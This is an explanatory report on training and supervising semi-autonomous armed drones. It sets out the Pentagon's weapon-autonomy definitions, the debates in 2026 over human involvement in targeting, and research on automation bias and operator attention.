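# Training and Rehearsal for People Who Supervise Semi-Autonomous Drones

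## What is a semi-autonomous drone, and what does its human supervisor do?

A semi-autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that does much of its work by itself while a person decides what it attacks. It may follow a route, search an area, recognise vehicles or keep its camera on a moving one. Some carry weapons and return to base, while others explode on the target. Armed forces call the person in charge of the drone its operator. As the flying becomes automatic, the operator's job becomes supervision, which means giving the drone a task, watching what it does, judging the information it sends back, and stopping it when something goes wrong. Critics say armed forces buy these drones faster than they prepare people to supervise them.

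Judging the charge requires defined terms, but there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a primer for members of the US Congress. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls this disagreement a critical gap and would update the American definitions instead of replacing them. Those definitions are in the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

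The January 2023 wording may soon change. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the update was due within 90 days, with a review every year. That deadline passed in early September, but no replacement text appears to be public as of early October 2026, so the 2023 wording is still the one to know.

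### Who picks the target

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon system, rather than a category between the other two. It selects and engages targets by itself, but is designed to let operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The 2012 version of the directive used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department dropped "human" in 2023 but defined an operator as a person, so the meaning did not change.

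A semi-autonomous weapon differs from an autonomous one in that a human operator selects its targets. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Nearly everything else may be automatic. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The Congressional Research Service notes that the categories depend on the operator's role and have little to do with how advanced the technology is. A crude drone that dives at the first warm engine it detects would be autonomous, while a very sophisticated one can be semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets.

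Much then depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The glossary's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks, or flotilla. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify, so an operator who specifies only the model, rather than particular tanks on a particular road, leaves the weapon to select the targets.

One provision makes this distinction less clear. Some homing munitions lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker (the sensor in the nose) switches on and detects whatever is in its view. The Department of Defense still counts these as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) to make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator chose. TTPs are the detailed methods by which a force carries out its doctrine, its official account of how it fights and organises.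 For instance, doctrine might give small attack drones to infantry companies, while the TTPs set out whom the operator calls before launch and how recent a sighting must be. Whether one of these munitions counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on how people use it. If the crew launches on an hour-old sighting, the seeker may find targets the operator didn't choose, even though the hardware is the same.

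The label also affects whether a weapon needs senior review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before being put into operational use. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode intended for autonomous action. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt only for certain defensive uses against equipment, such as protecting a crewed ship or base from a salvo too fast or too large for people to handle shot by shot, or protecting uncrewed vehicles already on operations.

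### One attack from start to finish

The table follows an invented but ordinary case. A ground commander wants to stop a column of armoured vehicles using an expendable drone that can recognise vehicles in its camera picture and home in on the one its operator marks. Forces divide the work differently, and in a small team one person may do the work listed in two of the table's columns.

| Step | The drone | The operator | The commander |
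|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Stores the route, the search area and the time limit | Enters them, and sets what the drone does if it loses its radio link | Authorises the mission, its purpose, its area and its limits |
| Launch | Takes off, flies the route, reports its position and condition | Launches it and checks its reports against the plan | Authorises the launch |
| Search | Scans the ground and flags objects that resemble armoured vehicles | Compares the flags with other information and redirects the search | Authorises any change of area |
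| Target selection | Keeps track of the candidates and may suggest an order | Decides which object, if any, is the target, and marks it | May reserve some kinds of target for a higher decision |
| Approval | Waits | Confirms that the attack fits the orders and the rules, or asks | Approves the attack, or has delegated approval in advance on set conditions |
| Engagement | Steers itself to the marked vehicle | Watches for a wrong track or for civilians, and breaks off if the design and the link allow | May order the operator to break off |
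| Assessment | Sends its last pictures | Reports what the drone hit, often with help from a second drone's camera | Decides whether to attack again or to open an inquiry |

Selection means choosing which object the weapon will attack. Approval means deciding whether anyone may attack it now, given the orders, the law and whoever is nearby. The two are easy to confuse because an experienced operator can do both within a few seconds. The Department of Defense places the duty of care on everyone who authorises the weapon's use, directs it or operates it. American targeting doctrine, which the Joint Staff revised in April 2026 without publishing it, keeps commanders answerable for "the priorities, effects, and timing" whatever automated tool they use, according to a Bloomberg report that the Indian broadcaster NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

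The planning row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. These limits work only if someone sets them sensibly beforehand. An operator who draws the search area too wide, perhaps an hour before any target appears, may not realize that this is a decision about the attack.

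### Three drones against the definitions

The first case is a hand-flown first-person-view drone, a small drone whose pilot wears goggles showing the picture from its camera. If the pilot steers it into the target, it most naturally falls outside the directive, because the Department of Defense excludes munitions that the operator guides manually. The Department gives laser- and wire-guided weapons as examples but does not mention first-person-view drones by name. If the pilot instead drops a grenade from the drone and flies the drone home, it looks more like what the glossary calls a remotely operated platform, one that an operator elsewhere actively controls. The directive covers armed platforms of that sort to the extent that they have autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. Automatic stabilisation, which keeps the aircraft level, does not change the classification, because it plays no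 part in choosing or engaging the target. Training for such a drone consists mostly of learning to fly it.

A drone is clearly a semi-autonomous weapon if the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and releases the controls, leaving the drone to fly the last stretch alone. The glossary lists homing in on a selected target among the permitted automatic functions. The drone stays in this category even if the radio link fails during the final run, because the operator has already selected the target.

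Suppose the marked truck passes behind a barn and the drone locks on to a different truck on the far side. The drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon under the glossary's definition, which depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage. This is an unintended engagement, the department's term for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. If the designers had built the drone to pick a substitute whenever it lost the first target, it would be an autonomous weapon. An observer on the ground could not tell the two kinds of drone apart. The operator has to know which kind is in the air and recognise when the lock has moved to the wrong target, a skill quite unlike flying.

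The last drone searches an area for a class of target, say air-defence launchers. If it sends a picture and waits for the operator to choose, it is semi-autonomous, however good its recognition software, because semi-autonomous weapons are also allowed to point out potential targets. If it attacks on its own, it is autonomous, because the operator has selected only a type of target and no particular launcher. Limiting the search to a box on the map does not change this. Adding a stop button makes the drone an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which is still autonomous. One aircraft could offer all of these behaviours as settings, and the department sends a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes to senior review as an autonomous one, unless an exemption applies. Switching from the semi-autonomous setting to an autonomous one changes the operator's job from judging pictures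 one at a time to foreseeing, before launch, everything in the box that the software might mistake for a launcher.

### Supervisory control, in the loop and on the loop

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. The supervisor sets goals for the machine, watches its progress and intervenes, instead of steering it continuously. Airline pilots do this for most of a long flight, and power station staff do it in the control room. The supervisor seldom acts but has to understand the machine well enough to know when to act. The Department of Defense therefore requires controls and displays to make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. All of this must be readily understandable to a *trained* operator, so operators need training even when the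 display is well designed.

A drone with a human "in the loop" waits for a person's decision before it acts, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. If the supervisor does nothing because of distraction, overload or radio failure, the in-the-loop drone doesn't attack, but the on-the-loop drone carries on with its attack. The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" to autonomous weapons in general.

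The match is useful but imperfect. A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous, and so in the loop, yet the decision to launch it may be final because nobody may be able to call it back. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't require a way to abort, but the definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires one that works even when the weapon system fails. The department counts degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, then, a drone is not operator-supervised if it keeps choosing and attacking targets after its link drops and the operator has no other way to end the engagement.

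The phrases also lack the official standing people often assume they have. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 directive does not use the phrase either. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The targeting doctrine of April 2026 does use the phrase, according to NDTV, but with a slightly different meaning. It describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems in which a human initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Initiating an action is separate from selecting a target. For example, a drone might start a search unprompted but leave a human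 to choose which vehicle to attack. So when an official promises that a human is always in the loop, as one did in reply to Bloomberg's questions, a reader still needs to know which decision the human makes and what happens if the human does not respond.

### Training, rehearsal and testing

Discussions of drones often lump together the different ways people can prepare for these jobs. Individual training teaches one person a skill, such as reading the drone's display or carrying out the procedure for a lost link (the loss of the data connection between drone and operator). Collective training brings a whole crew, unit or staff together, because much of the work in the table above requires people to talk to one another. For example, an operator gets approval from an officer, or a neighbouring unit reports that its own vehicles are on the same road. In the Department of Defense, the Under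 Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness is responsible for policy on both kinds of training.

Rehearsal is narrower than training and means practising a particular mission or likely situation beforehand, with the people and procedures the force would actually use. A crew that has trained together for months may still discover in rehearsal that the officer who must approve the attack is on a different radio network.

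Unlike testing, which checks whether the system works, rehearsal checks whether people can work with it. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a design meets its requirements. In operational testing, evaluators try the weapon in realistic conditions, which under the directive should include adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. An operational test with soldiers at the controls can resemble a rehearsal, and the two overlap, since the department's list of causes of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between human and machine. But the purpose of the test is to judge the weapon. If the evaluators use a hand-picked crew that has spent weeks with the engineers, the weapon may pass even though the ordinary crew that receives it a year later can't work with it.

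The Pentagon recently drew a similar distinction. On 28 September 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum on anti-drone weapons, mainly to get equipment approved faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the memorandum's principles. One is that buying, testing or delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which depends on training as well as personnel, policies and permissions.

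## Why do people remain in the command chain?

There are five common reasons for keeping people in charge of armed drones: the law of war, responsibility for mistakes, the unreliability of software, a commander's need to change course, and the acceptance of the public and allies. An officer who sets sensible limits before launch can satisfy some of these, but others call for someone to look at each target shortly before the attack. People who think a machine should never decide to kill a human being want that check for every attack on people, however accurate the machine becomes.

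### The law of war

Anyone who plans or decides on an attack has three main legal duties. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The main treaty is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties.

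These duties fall on people. A drone has no legal duties, any more than an artillery shell has.

Proportionality is the hardest of the three to hand over to software, because it takes more than recognising objects. Software might count the people standing near a truck, but deciding whether their deaths would be excessive requires knowing how much the truck matters to the day's fighting. A commander can sometimes make that judgment in advance. If enemy warships are crossing open sea far from any shipping lane, the facts will probably not change in the next half hour. But on a village road, a bus may pull up beside the truck a minute after the commander has decided.

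The law requires a person's judgment but does not fix how long before the explosion the person must make it. What counts as one attack is also open to argument. If each strike is an attack, each needs its own assessment, but one assessment might cover a whole operation against several vehicles if the operation counts as a single attack. In practice, the legal case for approving each strike is strong wherever civilians come and go, and much weaker where they are absent.

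### Responsibility for a wrongful attack

A court can try an officer and an army can dismiss one, but neither can punish a drone. If no person commands an attack, the families of the dead have nobody to hold to account.

Someone can be held accountable for a drone's attacks without approving each one. An officer who sends a drone to find and attack targets in a marked area can answer for that decision, much as an officer answers for an artillery barrage. But if the software does something nobody foresaw, the officer may be formally responsible without being guilty of any crime, because serious criminal charges usually depend on what the accused intended or knew.

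Approval narrows this gap because somebody saw the target and agreed to the attack. It can also put the blame on the wrong person. An operator who had four seconds and a blurred picture may be blamed for a fault in the recognition software or for a commander's haste. An inquiry would need to know what the drone detected, what it showed the operator and who had set its limits. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026. The bill would require weapons to keep the data and logic behind their target selection, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With good records and a named officer, limits set beforehand could largely meet the need for responsibility.

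### Machine error in unfamiliar conditions

Recognition software learns from examples, and it can fail when snow, camouflage or the local make of lorry differs from those examples. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the directive, adds that such systems often have problems with transparency and explainability, which makes the failures hard to predict. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012.

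How reliable a drone's target flags are depends on the surroundings as much as on the software. Suppose a search area contains ten missile launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries. The software flags nine in ten launchers, but it also mistakes one in a hundred lorries for a launcher. It will flag nine launchers and about ten lorries, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. In a stretch of desert with ten launchers and twenty lorries, the same software will flag nine launchers and usually no lorries.

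A person who checks each flag is essential in the first area but adds little in the second. A commander might therefore allow the drone more freedom in the desert, provided somebody knows roughly what traffic to expect there and the error rate measured in testing still holds. The weakness of limits set beforehand is that they cover only the conditions planners and testers thought of. The directive requires a weapon to stop or ask for help if it cannot keep to its limits, but software that mistakes a bus for a launcher may give no sign of doubt. The risk of error in unfamiliar conditions is therefore the best practical argument for having a person approve each attack, especially with a new system or in a new place.

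Some evidence suggests that developers share the worry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

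People make targeting mistakes too, and software might catch some of them. The April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine, which has new material on reducing civilian harm, came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg News reported that several targeting experts hope more automation will help with such problems, for instance by checking a proposed target against Google Maps and flagging anomalies for human review. Such checks would give the person better tools, but they do little to justify removing the person. However, an approver who accepts whatever the software proposes, a habit known as automation bias, is a weak check.

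### Escalation and changes of plan

Commanders keep people in the chain partly to be able to change their minds after giving orders. An attack that fits the morning's orders may be disastrous by the afternoon if a ceasefire has begun, a friendly company has reached the road ahead of schedule, or the government has decided that it wants no strikes near a border.

To keep control, commanders need a way to call the drone back or a short enough mission. A drone that can fly for only twenty minutes can be out of the commander's control for at most that long. One that can circle above a road for six hours needs a dependable link or an early cut-off time. Approving each attack is another way to keep control, but most targets don't require it.

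A commander may want to decide personally about targets where a single mistake could widen the war, such as a radar just across the border or a headquarters where foreign advisers work. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Liang writes that the Senate committee's draft would forbid the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate one. No time limit or geographic boundary would make an exception safe.

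### Public and allied acceptance

Armed forces depend on allies for bases and on voters for consent. In his letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego warned that friendly fire or civilian deaths could lead allied countries to deny the United States access, bases or overflight rights. He also warned that an enemy who knows these consequences has a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Americans put into service too quickly.

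Suppliers may also object. Anthropic, an AI company whose tools the Pentagon uses on classified networks, wanted assurances that the military would not put its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful and sought to label it a supply-chain risk, according to AP, and Anthropic sued.

Acceptance is an unreliable reason to keep people in the command chain because it depends on what people believe about a weapon. A government might calm its voters by promising a human in the loop, even if that human has almost nothing to do. An ally may care less about who approves a strike than about whether the drones stay away from its towns, so a boundary set before launch could do much to reassure it.

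Much of the public unease, however, rests on a moral claim that boundaries do not address. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, has urged states for years to ensure that machines never make life-and-death decisions. On this view, when a person dies because a sensor reading matched a pattern, human judgment about whether that person should be attacked is missing, and better software would not supply it.

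A sceptic can answer that artillery has always killed people whom no gunner saw. Defenders of the moral claim can reply that somebody still chose where the shells would fall and had a reason to think the enemy was there. They disagree about whether it is enough for a person to choose a place or a class of target, or whether somebody has to consider the particular people who will die. If somebody must consider them, a person has to approve every attack on people. Limits on the kind of target would partly meet that requirement, but a rule that allows attacks on vehicles still allows attacks on their crews.

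### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy addresses all of these concerns in one phrase, the Department of Defense's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not promise that a person will approve every attack, although it is easy to read it that way.

The judgment the directive requires concerns "the use of force", which includes deciding whether to send the weapon, where, when and against what. A commander can exercise this judgment before launch, without seeing the individual targets. The word "appropriate" also allows the level of judgment to vary. In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the American government explained that no fixed level suits every context, and that the right level may differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. The directive also contains a procedure for approving autonomous weapons,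 which would have almost no use if a person had to approve each attack.

The captain of a warship under missile attack may switch the defensive guns to automatic because the missiles will arrive faster than a crew can assess them one by one. The captain exercises judgment by recognising the threat, checking for friendly aircraft and deciding when to switch back. A drone searching a town for vehicles seems to call for much closer judgment, but the directive gives officers no scale for deciding how much. The stricter rule for semi-autonomous drones, that an operator must select the target, comes from the definition of that category, not from the phrase about judgment.

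The phrase does have substance, though. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, reviewers must verify that its displays, procedures and training have been shown to allow the required judgment. The 2023 revision also added a geographic limit to the existing time limit. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

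Human Rights Watch objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. Outsiders cannot infer this from past decisions either. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The department can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch would replace "judgment" with "meaningful human control", because control covers both the decision and the physical ability to stop the weapon. The 2023 revision instead deleted several references to control. An official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment.

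Those who value the flexibility think a single fixed rule would work badly. Requiring approval of every shot would rule out the automatic modes of ship and air defences that forces already rely on, and a rule loose enough to permit those modes would hardly restrain a drone over a town. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision at the Pentagon, told the news site Breaking Defense in 2022 that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound.

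The defence is convincing for a warship's guns. It is less convincing for small attack drones, because junior officers may use them among civilians and need to know how much human control is enough. The phrase "meaningful human control" would not help them much more, because "meaningful" is about as vague as "appropriate".

The Senate committee tries to fill the gap in its draft, which Liang reports would require weapons to allow supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an engagement, include a fail-safe for manual control and send adequate monitoring data to the people in charge. These requirements come close to putting a human on the loop for every weapon, but they would not require a human to approve each attack. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, so the stricter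 wording may not become law.

### The case for less human involvement

Officials' most common argument against requiring human approval is speed. If two sides have similar weapons and only one waits for a person's approval, that side may lose. The argument is most persuasive in defence, where a salvo may leave only seconds to respond, and the directive already allows for it.

The argument that human approval takes too long is less persuasive for many attack drones. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes nine minutes to reach a target 15 kilometres away, so an operator who takes ten seconds to approve the attack adds about 2 per cent to that time. Those seconds matter if the target is about to disappear under trees, or if fifty drones ask for approval at once. Otherwise, more of the delay is likely to come from finding the target and reaching the right officer, and software can shorten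 both without taking over the decision. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes Hegseth's remark, in the September 2026 speech announcing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, that war is changing "faster than the process to support it". He was talking about how the military organises and equips itself.

Jamming is a stronger argument against requiring human approval. A drone that needs approval becomes useless when the enemy blocks its radio, which is now routine in Ukraine. Operators can partly work around this by marking the target before the drone enters the jammed area and letting it fly the last stretch alone. Some drones also trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. Neither helps much if the drone has to search for targets deep inside the jammed area. The force must then either give up the mission or trust limits set beforehand,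 with nobody able to correct a mistake.

Operators are also scarce. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to the same Reuters report, and armies that want them in large numbers may not be able to give each one its own trained operator. The American services are still organising the work as a profession. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planners of the new command had until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics. The shortage is a real constraint, but drones still need careful supervision, just as aircraft still need careful flying when pilots are scarce. An army short of operators may reasonably try to let one operator supervise several drones, if the operator can still judge each attack.

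### The 2026 doctrine and the overdue directive

The speed argument now appears in official doctrine. The revised targeting publication has a new chapter on the future, according to Bloomberg News, which reviewed the unpublished text. The chapter says that fast-moving warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

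The document also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the document does not supply. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting says automation does not replace human thinking. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and other lessons.

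The Pentagon's reply was firmer than the doctrine. An official promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the new chapter because it describes present practice, while the chapter deals with what may come. The official did not promise that the practice would last.

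The updated directive that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was supposed to set the rules for any such change. Gallego quotes his memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) also lists among its goals AI systems that are reliable, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also limits who may restrain a weapon once it is in use. Anyone, including a commercial supplier, needs prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

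As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated directive appears to be public. Vincent's list of near-term dates from a 30 November Pentagon memorandum on the new command does not include one. The department may have finished an update without releasing it, as the Joint Staff did with the targeting doctrine, but the 2012 and 2023 versions were both public.

### Positions outside the United States

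The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. At the UN talks in November 2026, it urged states to prohibit those that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The restrictions it proposed in 2021 include limits on the type of target, the area and the duration, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. So even the ICRC does not insist on human approval of every attack on a military object. It objects to the American approach mainly because the directive does not prohibit any weapon outright.

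The British Ministry of Defence's position is closer to the Pentagon's. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explains that this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. This explanation is more candid than the American phrase because it explicitly accepts setting limits beforehand as human involvement. The ministry still does not specify which contexts require which form of involvement.

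The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that about 100 states supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia.

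On 21 November the states settled for a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns on international law, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Associated Press, via WFTV). Until at least 2028, each state will probably keep deciding for itself how much human involvement is enough, subject to the existing law of war.

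### A person able to judge

The ICRC, the Pentagon and the British Ministry of Defence place people at different points in the command chain, but all rely on someone who can judge and intervene. An operator who approves attacks needs a clear enough picture, enough time to look at it and the freedom to refuse. A supervisor on the loop needs a working link and must be paying attention during the few seconds that matter, perhaps after hours in which nothing happened. The officer who sets limits before launch needs to know how the software fails, but may never have seen this happen.

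Putting someone in the post does not guarantee any of this. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets one day, but told a conference in 2026 that people must first be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. That confidence could come from long practice with the weapon, or from never having seen it go wrong. Some senators worry that practice may decline as software does more of the work. Liang notes that a separate section of their draft bill would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects essential military skills.

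## What goes wrong when people supervise automated weapons?

The fear that people lose skills as machines take over their work is much older than military AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a British psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, is the classic account of the problem. Designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but they never manage to automate all of it. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

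Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding to find the fault. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process from one level to another smoothly and in very few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. But physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may handle the process like a beginner. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

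Operators can lose skills that the automation usually makes unnecessary. Suppose a drone has flown the last stretch of every attack by itself for six months, and then smoke breaks its lock on the target. The operator has a few seconds to take over, but last steered by hand on the training course. Judgment can fade in the same way. An operator who always works from the software's flags may gradually lose the ability to spot a camouflaged launcher without them.

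Automating more of the work does not get rid of human error. A later journal article, also called *Ironies of Automation*, explains that people remain part of the system even after they stop operating it. On a drone mission, somebody still draws the search area, loads the map and chooses the pictures used to train the software to recognize a launcher.

### Attention and awareness

Operators can miss things on long watches even when their skills are fresh. Bainbridge, citing laboratory research, argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A drone circling above a road may send back hours of video in which the road is empty. If a family walks up to the target in the fifth hour, the operator may not notice them, even while looking straight at the screen.

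An alert operator can still misunderstand the situation. Researchers divide situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A drone operator might see four lorries, recognise them as a supply convoy and predict that they will reach a village in five minutes.

In *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024) focus on supervisors' ability to predict changes in the scene. They work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which has built an experimental swarm of surveillance drones. They argue that a supervisor can leave the swarm alone while the scene is simple, but has to work much more closely with it once civilians appear near military targets. A supervisor who does not anticipate that change will start working closely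 with the swarm too late. The paper explains the problem clearly and proposes an experiment, but reports no results.

Drones make it hard for operators to build up awareness of a situation. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, summarised the work of a NATO group from seven countries. The group used the term "keyhole perspective" for the limited view an operator gets when the data link is thin or the sensor covers only part of the scene. If the link is lost, the operator can't notice surprises or react to them. Remote crews also miss much of what a crew on board would see, hear and feel. The group noted that people on the ground may have access to more sources of information than people in an aircraft, which could be an advantage if a good display brings those sources together. A soldier with a tablet in a trench probably won't have this advantage.

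The effects of poor awareness appear when the automation fails. People who have been watching a machine work are slow to take over from it, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in a 1995 experiment that automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. When the expert system failed, slower decisions accompanied poorer awareness of the situation. The researchers attributed the problem mainly to the shift from active work to passive watching, and found that people lost less awareness when they kept more control.

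That finding suggests giving the operator part of the decision to make. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested this idea with several arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic control. On a drone, the operator might rank the targets while the software flies. If the software then lost track of a vehicle, the operator would still know which vehicles mattered and where they had been. A commander could not work out from a laboratory navigation exercise how many seconds this would save.

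### Confusion about modes

Mode confusion means believing that a machine is in one setting when it is in another. It is especially dangerous on a drone that can operate with a person either in the loop or on the loop. An operator who doubts that a flagged vehicle is a valid target may do nothing, thinking that the drone is waiting for approval, but if the drone is in its on-the-loop setting, it will attack unless the operator stops it.

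Automatic safety functions add to the confusion. The Norwegian drones react automatically if they lose their link, run low on battery or stray outside their area, and the reaction can differ from mission to mission. When a drone turns round unexpectedly, the operator has to work out which condition triggered the turn and remember what the drone is set to do next on that mission. An operator who mistakes a low battery for a lost link may waste a minute trying to restore a working connection.

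### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the machine. A drone operator might approve a target that the software has labeled a missile launcher but that is visibly a tractor with a raised loader. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine raised no alert. The operator might look only at the boxes the software has drawn and miss soldiers from a friendly unit standing outside them.

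An older flight experiment, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), measured both kinds of error. When the computer gave deliberately false prompts, participants made errors 65 per cent of the time, although their instruments contradicted the computer. When the computer gave no prompt for events that the gauges plainly showed, participants missed about 41 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent for people with no computer aid. The aid had apparently led its users to stop looking at the gauges.

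More recent work has moved to military decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

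People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in their understanding before they have learned its limits. If they are right, a one-day introduction to AI could leave drone operators more trusting of it than no course at all.

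However, the curve includes every switch, even switches to the right answer, so it measures reliance on the AI rather than mistakes. Two smaller results are more relevant to drones. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they were less able to check the AI's answer, and less often if they had done well in practice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how military people treat AI advice. The researchers ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey of similar age who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to get the answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public.

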